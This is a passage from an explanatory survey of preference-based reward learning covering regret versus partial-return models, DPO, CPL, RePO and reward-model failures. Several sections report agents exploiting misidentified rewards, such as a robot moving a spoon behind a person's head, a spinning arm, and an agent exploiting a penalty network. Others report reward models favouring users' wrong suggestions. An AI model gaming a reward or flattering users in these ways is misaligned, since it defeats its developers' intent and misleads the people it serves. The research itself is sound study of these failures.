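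The unknown constant can't affect CPL, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1. If a policy takes two actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, adding the same amount to both logarithms could change the probabilities to 1.6 and 0.4, which add up to 2. This gives CPL the main benefit of acting greedily without searching through every possible movement of a robot arm for the one with the highest score.

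### How harmless the mistake is

Knox and colleagues conclude that using a learned advantage as a reward is usually not ruinous, provided the data account for the unknown constant. But they also find that it often biases agents towards or against ending a task, so they caution against concluding from their results that it's safe to "put your faith in the partial return preference model".

The 2023 preprint said that the limited harm "explains" why methods based on partial return have worked so well, while the published version says that it "may explain" this. The weaker wording seems right. Christiano and colleagues got many of their good results from a synthetic labeler that actually added up rewards, so those results don't need this explanation. The explanation could apply to their results from human labels, especially since their episodes had a fixed length, which makes a constant shift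 harmless.

If we were certain that people judge by regret, I would expect acting greedily to be the better choice. Without that certainty, there is a good argument for the standard procedure. The table compares the two, assuming that the scores are exact and that the data determine the constant.

| What the learned scores are | Agent takes the highest score | Agent trains on the scores as rewards |
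|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Can be shortsighted | Optimal |
| Optimal advantages | Optimal | Optimal |
| Advantages over a weaker policy | At least as good as that policy | Optimal |

The corridor illustrates the first row. Its true rewards are all −1, so a greedy agent would wander at random. Knox and colleagues mention this in the preprint as an attraction of the standard procedure, which can work whether people judge by total reward or by regret.

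The last row covers labelers who compare the agent's decisions with those of an imperfect agent, as Dandekar and colleagues suggest they do. Advantages over any policy are also a case of potential shaping, with that policy's state values as the potential, so training on them preserves the optimal policies. If the cliff road saves the car 10 points but the labeler expects the car to lose 20 on average from falls, choosing that road has an advantage of −10, and a greedy car avoids it. Driving the road without falling then has a total advantage of 20, because the car avoids the loss the labeler expected. A car that trains on these advantages and learns to drive perfectly can get both, for a total of 10, so it correctly takes the cliff road.

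All of this depends on people subtracting the full value of the state a clip starts in. In the delivery study they seemed to subtract only about half. Suppose the van is two steps from the destination, in a state worth 48, and wastes a step by driving into the edge of the map. The advantage of that step is −1 + 48 − 48 = −1. If labelers subtract only half of the starting value, the step scores −1 + 48 − 24 = 23, and a van trained on such scores would stay there forever. The delivery study avoided this problem because its reward function had only six weights and couldn't store a separate score for each location. A neural network can store separate scores, so it could have this problem, and the Atari agent that stopped at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge may be an example.

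A learned advantage is also a poor substitute for a reward function when the environment changes. Suppose someone cuts a door in the corridor's left-hand wall, so that stepping left from A now leads straight to the goal. If an agent trains again with the true rewards, it learns to step left, because the door gives a total reward of -1 and the old route gives -2. If it trains with the old advantages instead, the door still gives -1 but the old route gives 0, so the agent keeps walking right.

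## Whether the dispute matters for language models

In standard fine-tuning, a language model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, and then the episode ends. Because no further steps follow, calling the score a reward or an advantage makes no difference to the training. But people also use language models for long conversations and for tasks that take many steps, where the choice between the two readings can change how the model should be trained.

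### One prompt, one answer

Researchers call a one-step task like this a contextual bandit. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. Nothing follows the answer, so its action value is its reward, and its optimal advantage is its reward minus that of the best possible answer. If the three possible answers have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, their advantages are 0, −1 and −3. The differences between answers are the same in rewards as in advantages, so labelers choose with the same probabilities whether they go by reward or by regret, and the model learns to prefer the same answer.

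The penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used to keep a model close to its original version doesn't change this. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives a formula for the best policy once the penalty counts:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π_ref the original model and β the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 2 and 1, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by e raised to the reward gives weights of 0.5 × 7.39 = 3.69 and 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36, so Z is 5.05 and the new probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Subtracting 2 from both rewards shrinks the weights and Z by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

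Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They treat the original model as a prior belief about what to write, the score as evidence, and the result of the formula above as the updated belief. If they are right, it hardly matters whether the score is really a "reward", since it only reweights finished texts.

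Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who have spent years on the difference between preference models, also accept that single-step training effectively removes it.

### Conversations that continue

ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and the assistant that Yuntao Bai and others trained at Anthropic hold multi-turn conversations, but their developers trained them to maximise the score of each reply separately, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues call this "an unexplained decision", because rewards in a sequential task are supposed to be added up over the whole task.

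Suppose a user writes that a program keeps crashing. The assistant can guess at a fix, which ends the conversation, or ask for the error message and give the right fix one turn later.

| Reply | Reward now | Reward next turn | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at a fix | 4 | none | −6 |
| Ask for the error message | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Labelers who judge a reply by its immediate reward prefer a guess to a question 98% of the time. An assistant trained on their choices with a discount factor of 0 will guess, although asking is worth 10 and guessing only 4. Labelers who judge by regret nearly always prefer the question. An assistant trained on their choices will ask with any discount factor, because an exact advantage already accounts for later turns.

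Knox and colleagues therefore propose that developers have been learning an optimal advantage function all along. Under this interpretation, the code stays the same and developers no longer have to justify the odd discount factor. Standard fine-tuning also scores a reply without taking the user's response into account. A reward could depend on that response, for example on whether a suggested fix worked, but an advantage depends only on the state and the action.

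This explains existing practice more neatly, but that isn't evidence about labelers. Developers may have trained shortsighted assistants without serious problems, since many replies can be judged on their own. The delivery study can't settle the question either, because its participants knew the rewards and could see the whole map, whereas a labeler who reads one reply has to imagine what the user would write next.

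The choice of account matters in practice when a developer wants the model to plan across a whole conversation. The developer might keep the existing scores and train the model to maximize their total. Labelers usually compare replies to the same message, so their choices don't reveal whether a constant has been added to the scores of all replies to that message, and the constant can differ between messages. These constants have no effect when the model is trained on each reply separately, but they change the total for a conversation. For example, if the scores were advantages with 2 added to each, a needless question that wastes the user's time might score 1 instead of −1, and the assistant would increase its total by asking such questions forever.

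Knox and colleagues suggest using the regret model to learn a proper reward function instead. Unlike the partial return formula, this model accounts for the discount factor even when labelers compare single replies. They admit that their method is hard to apply to language models because it has to calculate advantages repeatedly. Nobody has a short list of features for describing a conversation, comparable to coins and roadblocks.

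### Turns and tokens

A language model also makes decisions within each answer, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In arguments about training, "sequential" can refer to either level.

| | Across turns | Within an answer |
|---|---|---|
| State | The conversation so far | The prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | A whole reply | The next token |
| What happens next | The user responds, unpredictably | The text is one token longer |
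| What labelers usually compare | Two replies to the same message | Two complete answers |

The objection to a discount factor of 0 concerns turns in a conversation rather than the tokens within a reply, since the user responds only to the whole reply. Knox and colleagues regard writing token by token as an artificial restriction that makes it practical to choose from an enormous number of possible replies. They take no position on whether to use reinforcement learning to choose the tokens, but point out that it works the same way whether the score at the end is a reward or an advantage.

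The usual algorithm for the inner task is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It gives the model the reward model's score at the last token and only the penalty for drifting before that. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) see a contradiction here, because the reward model treats the answer as a single action while PPO estimates values for every token.

### Fitting the language model directly

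Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It solves the formula for the best policy for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

In the example with two answers, the first has a reward of ln(0.73/0.5) + ln 5.05 = 0.38 + 1.62 = 2. Calculating Z for a real language model would mean adding up every possible answer. Fortunately, the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

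$$P(1 \succ 2) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO adjusts the language model itself, π, until this formula fits the recorded choices. Each adjustment makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, and the adjustment is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. The model could degenerate without this weighting. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

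The scores in the example are advantages, although the subtitle of *Direct Preference Optimization* is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The scores are 0.38 and −0.62, which are the rewards minus 1.62, the value of the prompt under the best policy when the penalty is included. The best advantage can be positive, again because of the penalty.

### The same loss, token by token

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO again with each token as an action. They assume that labelers add up the rewards of the tokens, and that both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. For the best policy, each token then satisfies

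$$\beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where s is the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with that token added. The right-hand side is the reward plus potential shaping, with the state value as the potential, and therefore the token's optimal advantage.

When we add up this equation over the tokens of an answer, the intermediate values cancel. The prompt has the same value for both answers, and the value after the end of each answer is zero, so the difference between the two sums is the difference in total reward. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the left-hand sides add up to the score that DPO already used. The training procedure doesn't change, but each token now has its own score.

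To see what those scores do, suppose the model writes two words and has two equally likely options for each. One of the four possible answers is right and has a reward of 2, the other three have a reward of 0, and β is 1.

| Answer | Reward | Score of first word | Score of second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words right | 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| Only the first word right | 0 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
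| First word wrong | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

The right answer scores 2 more than each wrong one, as it should. But the reward arrives only at the end, while the scores penalize the word that made the answer wrong. Once the first word is wrong, no second word can make the answer right, so the second word scores 0.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. One post mentioned a job offer of $38,000, and the researchers changed its summary to mention an offer of $250,000 and a management position. The token scores changed clearly at both errors and barely elsewhere. The researchers describe this as an early sign from a few examples and call for a larger study.

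The researchers also tested beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step instead of one. If the token scores are advantages, searching for the most probable text under the trained model is equivalent to searching for high reward, including future reward. Keeping five partial answers raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summary by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse. The researchers read this as a sign of over-optimisation, which would fit a search over an imperfect learned function.

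The token reading also explains why preferred answers often become less probable during DPO training. The average score of answers from the original model equals minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new models, so it has to fall as soon as the two differ. Developers often begin by fine-tuning the original model on the preferred answers, and then the average score of those answers has to fall too, so a low score doesn't mean that an answer is bad.

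Comparisons between complete answers to the same prompt don't help decide how people choose, because partial return and regret predict the same choices in that case. Rafailov and colleagues derive advantages from rewards, and they leave open whether fitting the policy directly works better than fitting a reward function and then training on it.

### Starting from regret instead

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) reaches nearly the same loss from the opposite assumption, that labelers judge by regret. Hejna and colleagues mainly use a version in which the agent earns a bonus for varied behaviour instead of paying a penalty for departing from a reference policy. A segment's score then depends only on the policy π:

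$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The two segments can start in different states and stop before the end of the task, because no leftover state value has to cancel. With one-step segments from the same state and a penalty for departing from a reference policy, CPL becomes DPO.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if the labels follow the regret model and are unlimited. With a finite number of labels, it still learns the best policy for some reward function, though not necessarily the right one. Many policies also tie, including some that favour actions that don't appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues break the ties by giving the losing segment slightly less weight, which favours policies that stick to actions in the data.

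In robot arm tests, CPL worked with long segments. The researchers trained policies to succeed about half the time, recorded 2,500 episodes from each and cut out segments of 64 steps. When every segment appeared in many comparisons, CPL improved more than P-IQL, which trains on the learned scores as rewards. In that setting, with camera images as input, CPL did better than P-IQL on four of six tasks and tied on a fifth, using 2.1 million parameters to P-IQL's 9.6 million. PPO didn't consistently beat CPL either, despite collecting 3.84 million extra steps of experience. The labels in these tests were based on estimated regret, so they matched CPL's assumption about labelers by design.

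Other researchers have since built on CPL, usually for agents that have to respect safety limits. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* adopts it partly because of the criticism of partial return. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, are less concerned about that criticism. They describe both preference models as mainstream and say that, even if people judge by regret, fitting a reward function in the usual way and maximising it leads to an equivalent optimal policy. They use CPL because it avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning. The equivalence holds for exact advantages, but the grid experiments by Knox and colleagues showed that it can fail for learned ones.

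### RePO and the model that wrote the answer

Kim and colleagues apply regret to language models in a method called regret-based preference optimization, or RePO. Their regret is the one from *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, which also counts the later mistakes of the policy that produced the segment:

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = -\alpha\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - D\right]$$

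The logarithm is DPO's token score. D measures how far the model that generated the answer would diverge from the best policy over the rest of the answer. Calculating D exactly would require generating many continuations from every token, so RePO estimates it from the recorded answer. If the generating model gave each remaining token a probability of 0.8 and the model in training gives it 0.4, the estimate is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. When the generating model's probabilities are unknown, a simpler version treats the recorded answer as the only one that model could have produced.

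The researchers trained two small Qwen models in two experiments. For general helpfulness, four other Qwen models each answered 16,000 questions, and GPT-5-mini graded the answers. The best answer was labeled preferred and a random other answer was labeled rejected. For mathematics, a program checked eight solutions per question and the correct ones counted as preferred, which gave more than 60,000 pairs. The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, a method that learns from answers marked good or bad and uses a loss function based on research into how people feel about gains and losses. All numbers are percentages.

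| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 1.7 billion | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
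| MATH (competition problems) | 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beats DPO in all seven rows, often by a lot, but KTO beats RePO in four of them. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers tuned settings only for RePO and ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods, so some of RePO's lead over DPO there may come from the tuning.

Another experiment tested whether RePO already accounts for an unfinished solution being worse than a finished one. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions and added about 30,000 pairs in which the complete version was preferred. DPO's score on GSM8K with the smaller model rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's stayed at about 80%. However, the paper's main comparison puts DPO at 77.3% on the same test without any extra pairs, so it is unclear how much they helped.

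These results provide little evidence about how people judge. Kim and colleagues motivate RePO with psychological research on imagining the future and comparing it with alternatives, but an AI judge and an answer checker supplied all the labels. Each pair also consists of complete answers to the same prompt, and for such pairs, regret as Knox and colleagues define it would give the same loss as DPO. RePO's lead over DPO must therefore come from the extra term about the writer, or from tuning, so it doesn't support regret over partial return.

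### Comparing sentences

SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, also has no reward model. In its account, labelers add the rewards in the segment to a forecast for the policy they are watching. The researchers place this account between partial return and regret.

1. The current policy produces some behaviour, and the computer cuts it into segments and pairs them at random.
2. Several labelers judge each pair. The share who prefer one segment gives an estimate of the gap between the scores, so 73% means a gap of about 1.
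3. The computer makes the actions in the better segment more probable and those in the worse one less probable, in proportion to the gap. A limit stops any update from changing the policy too much.
4. The new policy produces fresh behaviour, and the process repeats.

On three simulated robots, SP3O did better than three other methods without reward models when episodes were longest. The researchers tested SP3O with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps, which gave it three chances on each robot, and it did better than the other methods with at least one of those lengths. They simulated 50 labels for every pair, which would be expensive to collect from people, and they acknowledge that the method needs a great deal of feedback throughout training.

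They also used SP3O to make GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, less toxic. The model wrote continuations of up to 64 tokens to prompts that tend to provoke abuse. SP3O split these into sentences and compared random pairs of sentences, while the other methods compared whole continuations. The program Detoxify scored the toxicity of each text, and the clearly less toxic one in a pair counted as preferred. For the same drift from the original model, SP3O reached lower toxicity than a version of DPO that labels fresh answers during training, and did about as well as P3O, the method it extends. With continuations of 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O improved faster and the other two more slowly.

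Comparing shorter pieces therefore seems useful when texts are long. But the language test did not include the forecast that distinguishes SP3O's account of human choice. Detoxify rated each sentence as written, which is closer to partial return, and the researchers recorded only which sentence won, not by how much.

### Agents, users and luck

In 2023, Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset of preferences over several turns of conversation with a language model. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues listed multi-turn conversation and agents that browse the web as future uses of DPO. In April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, developers had still not widely built multi-turn comparisons into training. For mathematics and programming, developers often use automatic checkers, which remove the need to infer a reward function from choices. Kim and colleagues point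 out that customer service, teaching and many safety-critical decisions have no reliable checker, so preferences remain important there.

Rafailov and colleagues could cancel the state values because adding a token to a text always has the same result. Longer tasks can involve luck because a user's reply or a search result is less predictable. Assmus and colleagues object that this unpredictability makes DPO unsuitable for general tasks. In the notation used for the lottery ticket, the total reward of a complete run is the value of the starting state, plus the advantages of the decisions, plus luck. Comparing two runs from the same starting state still cancels the starting value, but not the luck.

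Suppose an agent has to update a company's software. Making a backup first reduces its reward by 1. Without a backup, the update goes well 90% of the time and destroys data the other 10%, which reduces the reward by 100, so skipping the backup loses 10 on average. Labelers who judge by regret count skipping the backup as 9 worse than making one, so they almost always prefer a careful agent that makes one to a careless agent that doesn't. Labelers who judge by results prefer the careless agent 73% of the time when its update goes well and almost never when it destroys data, or 66% of the time overall.

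DPO and CPL have no term for luck, so given that 66%, both would train the agent to skip the backup. The same code would train it to make a backup if the labelers judged by regret. A separate reward model could work with labelers who judge by results if it scored what happened as well as what the agent did. It would learn to score data loss very low, and the agent would learn during training how often data loss happens.

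## Why a reward model can predict choices well and still be wrong

Even an engineer who knows exactly how labelers choose can end up with a bad reward function. Labelers compare a limited range of behaviour, and the learner's inductive bias determines how it scores everything else. Training then pushes the agent towards the highest scores, which may belong to behaviour that no labeler has seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated labelers in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They use "reward misidentification" for a learned reward function that does well on test comparisons but leads to bad behaviour when an agent maximises it.

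### High test scores and failed tasks

The main experiments used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, an arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an agent on the true reward function, then made it act at random on anywhere from none to all of its steps. This produced 324 runs of very different quality. A program compared all 52,326 possible pairs and always marked the run with more true reward as preferred.

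These labelers therefore judged by partial return and never made a mistake. The reward model, a small neural network, also assumed that they judged by partial return, and its inputs included everything it needed to compute the true reward. The researchers then trained new agents on the learned function for a million steps. The table shows how often these agents succeeded, averaged over three training runs. Test accuracy is the share of 1,770 new comparisons that the reward model ranked correctly.

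| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The agents failed even though they were good at maximising the learned reward. In Reacher, the learned function rated the failed policy far above the policy trained on the true reward, with totals of 45 and 3. Under the true reward function, the totals were −43 and −6.

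The preference model didn't cause the failure either, because it was based on the property that the labelers actually judged. The failure is therefore separate from the choice between reward and regret. An engineer who switched to regret would still have to rely on a network's predictions about behaviour outside the data. The misfit of the Bradley–Terry formula that Pukdee and colleagues analyse can't explain the failure, since every run had a true score.

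### The spoon behind the head

In nearly all of the Feeding robot's training runs, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. To simplify, suppose the true reward is minus the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the network learns minus the signed distance, which is negative when the spoon is behind the mouth.

| Position of the spoon | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
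| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

The two functions agree everywhere in front of the face, so comparisons of ordinary runs can't show which is right. The test comparisons came from the same kind of runs, so they couldn't either. But an agent that maximises the learned function moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, as the robot did.

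In the Reacher task, the simulated arm learned to fold up and spin. Faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, and the model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that touched the target. But a spinning arm moves much faster than anything in the data, so the speed term outweighed everything else in the predicted reward.

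The signed distance is also a simpler function than the true one, which changes direction at the mouth. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar bias in fine-tuned GPT-2. In one task, the model had to continue a film review positively if the prompt gave the film more than 6 out of 10, and negatively otherwise. The word "review" usually accompanied the high ratings, so the model could rely on the word instead of the rating. About 5% of the training prompts had to pair the word with a low rating before the model handled such prompts well. When the real cue was easier to detect, 1% was enough, but the task with the hardest cue required 50%. These experiments tested policies, not reward models, though both are neural networks that learn from limited data.

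Misidentification isn't inevitable. Tien and colleagues tested HalfCheetah, a running robot whose reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, which was a direct input to the reward model. With the largest dataset, the learned function correctly rated the good policy above the policy trained on that function, so the remaining failure came from training the agent.

### Irrelevant features, hidden causes and noise

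Reacher's true reward doesn't depend on the joint angles or speeds, and removing such irrelevant inputs greatly improved the agent. The agent did worse as more of them remained. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the distance to the mouth is relevant and the network had only learned the wrong sign for it.

Larger networks didn't reliably help. Tien and colleagues compared two network sizes using EPIC, which measures the difference between two reward functions and is 0 when they are equivalent. The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward on the training data (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour the agents later produced (0.71 against 0.60).

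When the reward model had no information about the food, the Feeding robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the contents, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. With a reward model that received all the relevant information, it succeeded 97% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so only the reward model needed that information. The same problem could easily arise with human labelers, who might watch a video that shows the food while the reward model receives only positions and forces.

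In Itch Scratching, the information was available but hard to combine. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model did not learn this rule even with more data, a bigger network or the irrelevant inputs removed. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether a scratch had just happened.

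The noise experiments are the most relevant to the dispute over preference models. One simulated labeler made mistakes at exactly the rate the logistic formula predicts, so the assumed preference model was correct for both the property and the noise. It mislabeled fewer than 3% of pairs. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse, and adding more noisy comparisons seemed to make them even worse.

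The theorems showing that such mistakes are useful assume unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, including runs where the spoon is behind the head. With limited data, a flexible network may learn an irrelevant feature that happens to explain the mistakes.

### More data, better questions and reasons

Collecting more comparisons helped Feeding but did little for the other two tasks.

| Comparisons | Runs compared | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
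|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 40 | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| 7,140 | 120 | 5% | 44% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 324 | 10% | 60% | 1% |

The largest dataset has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many runs, all produced in the same way. More varied runs should be more useful than more comparisons. For example, a few runs with the spoon behind the head, labelled as bad, would directly contradict the signed distance.

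Comparing the agent's own behaviour during training should supply such runs, and it prevented strange behaviour in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment. Tien and colleagues tried it in a preliminary test with 50 rounds. In each round, they added comparisons involving ten runs from the latest policy, then updated the reward model and the agent. The reward model's test error stayed low, but the agent still performed badly.

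They also tried subtracting a penalty when the agent's behaviour differed from the training data. A second network, trained to tell the two apart, estimated the difference. This made performance worse, because the agent learned to exploit that network's errors too. The penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used for text is probably harder to exploit, since it compares the known probabilities of two language models.

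In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) looked for better questions to ask about a fixed set of recorded runs. In some of their grid tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents stop only at the goal, calm water predicts success perfectly, so the reward model can learn to reward calm water, and a new agent can earn that reward by standing still anywhere.

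IMPEC, the method Chen and colleagues propose, keeps a ranked list of runs and adds the run it estimates would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward model. It finds that run's place by comparing it with a few runs already on the list. Placing a run in a list of 100 takes about seven comparisons and gives a preference label between the new run and each of the 100. With the same number of comparisons as the other methods, IMPEC had the highest average return on five of six tasks, and on the sixth every method did badly. In a task with lava to avoid, its average was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for the standard method. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, since they ran each method only five times per task. They also warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to noise. One wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place and produce many wrong labels.

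A robot can also direct its questions at whatever a person's earlier teaching left unclear. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person first demonstrates a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee, but may pay little attention to one aspect, such as the distance to people nearby. The robot keeps what it learned about the other aspects, discards its estimate for this one, and asks the person to compare movements that differ in it. It also explains what to focus on. In simulations with few questions, starting from this corrected estimate beat standard question selection by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the corrected estimate and the explanations each helped, and combining them helped more.

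This method needs a list of candidate features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If the list for the Feeding robot contained only the signed distance, no question could lead to the right reward, because no weight makes the mouth the best place for the spoon.

Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, consider a person who wants a robot to pick up a large box. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the person's choices fit a preference for red as well as they fit a preference for large boxes. The person can remove the ambiguity by adding "because it picks up the large box." The method turns this sentence into a direction in the network's internal representation and trains the reward model to explain the choice by differences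 along that direction. On test data where the old associations no longer held, this reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends collecting reasons for language models too, since a choice between two answers doesn't reveal why someone made it.

### Style and length in language models

Length, confidence and formatting often accompany quality in text, so a reward model can learn to score those features instead of quality. *SteerRM* (2026) cites results from RM-Bench, a test that controls for style, where many reward models did little better than guessing in the hardest setting.

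Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They found several biases:

- An older model favoured long answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite one and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.
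- Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty.
- When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time, even though they had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that matched each bias and removing it. Average accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed; the length correction lowered it from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same technique didn't work for the bias toward agreeing with users, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

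Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter but more overconfident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The reason is the same as in Feeding, where the test runs never went behind the head. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had worked. They recommend examining the answers a model produces after training and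 measuring several possible biases at once.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes updating the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to the comparisons most relevant to the policy's current behaviour. In a small artificial example, the original reward model soon became inaccurate, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. With the updates, the policy came close to optimal in three rounds.

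### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts answers in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a reward model that ranks answers perfectly can work poorly for training, because how far apart the scores are also matters.

Suppose a language model is equally likely to give either of two answers. If a reward model scores them 0 and 1, training pushes the language model towards the better one 100 times as strongly as if the scores were 0.50 and 0.51. Multiplying the second pair of scores by 100 would make the push equally strong, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But even on that scale, the push can still be weak if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the language model's usual answers and widely different scores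 to answers it rarely writes.

However accurately a reward model ranks answers, training is provably slow if its scores for the language model's own answers have low variance. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum by 10.

To test this, they used several reward models to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgment. The table shows some of the rewards they compared.

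| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on answers from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the language model's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from answers by other models | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking with the scores pushed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

A perfectly accurate reward with low variance improved the language model more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Early in training, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. Across the rewards tested, variance correlated at 0.83 with improvement after one pass through the data, while accuracy alone correlated negatively. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, including one the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to improve the model.

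Accuracy still matters despite this result. When training with a learned reward model continued long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Reward models that ranked other models' answers well but the language model's own answers badly worked poorly for training and tended to cause this decline. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

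In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) add that some mistakes in a reward model can help. If a mediocre answer is common and the best one is rare, training on the true reward can first make the mediocre answer dominant and then stall for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids this. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and found that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicted how much the language model improved. A modified measure that ignores some harmless errors usually predicted improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

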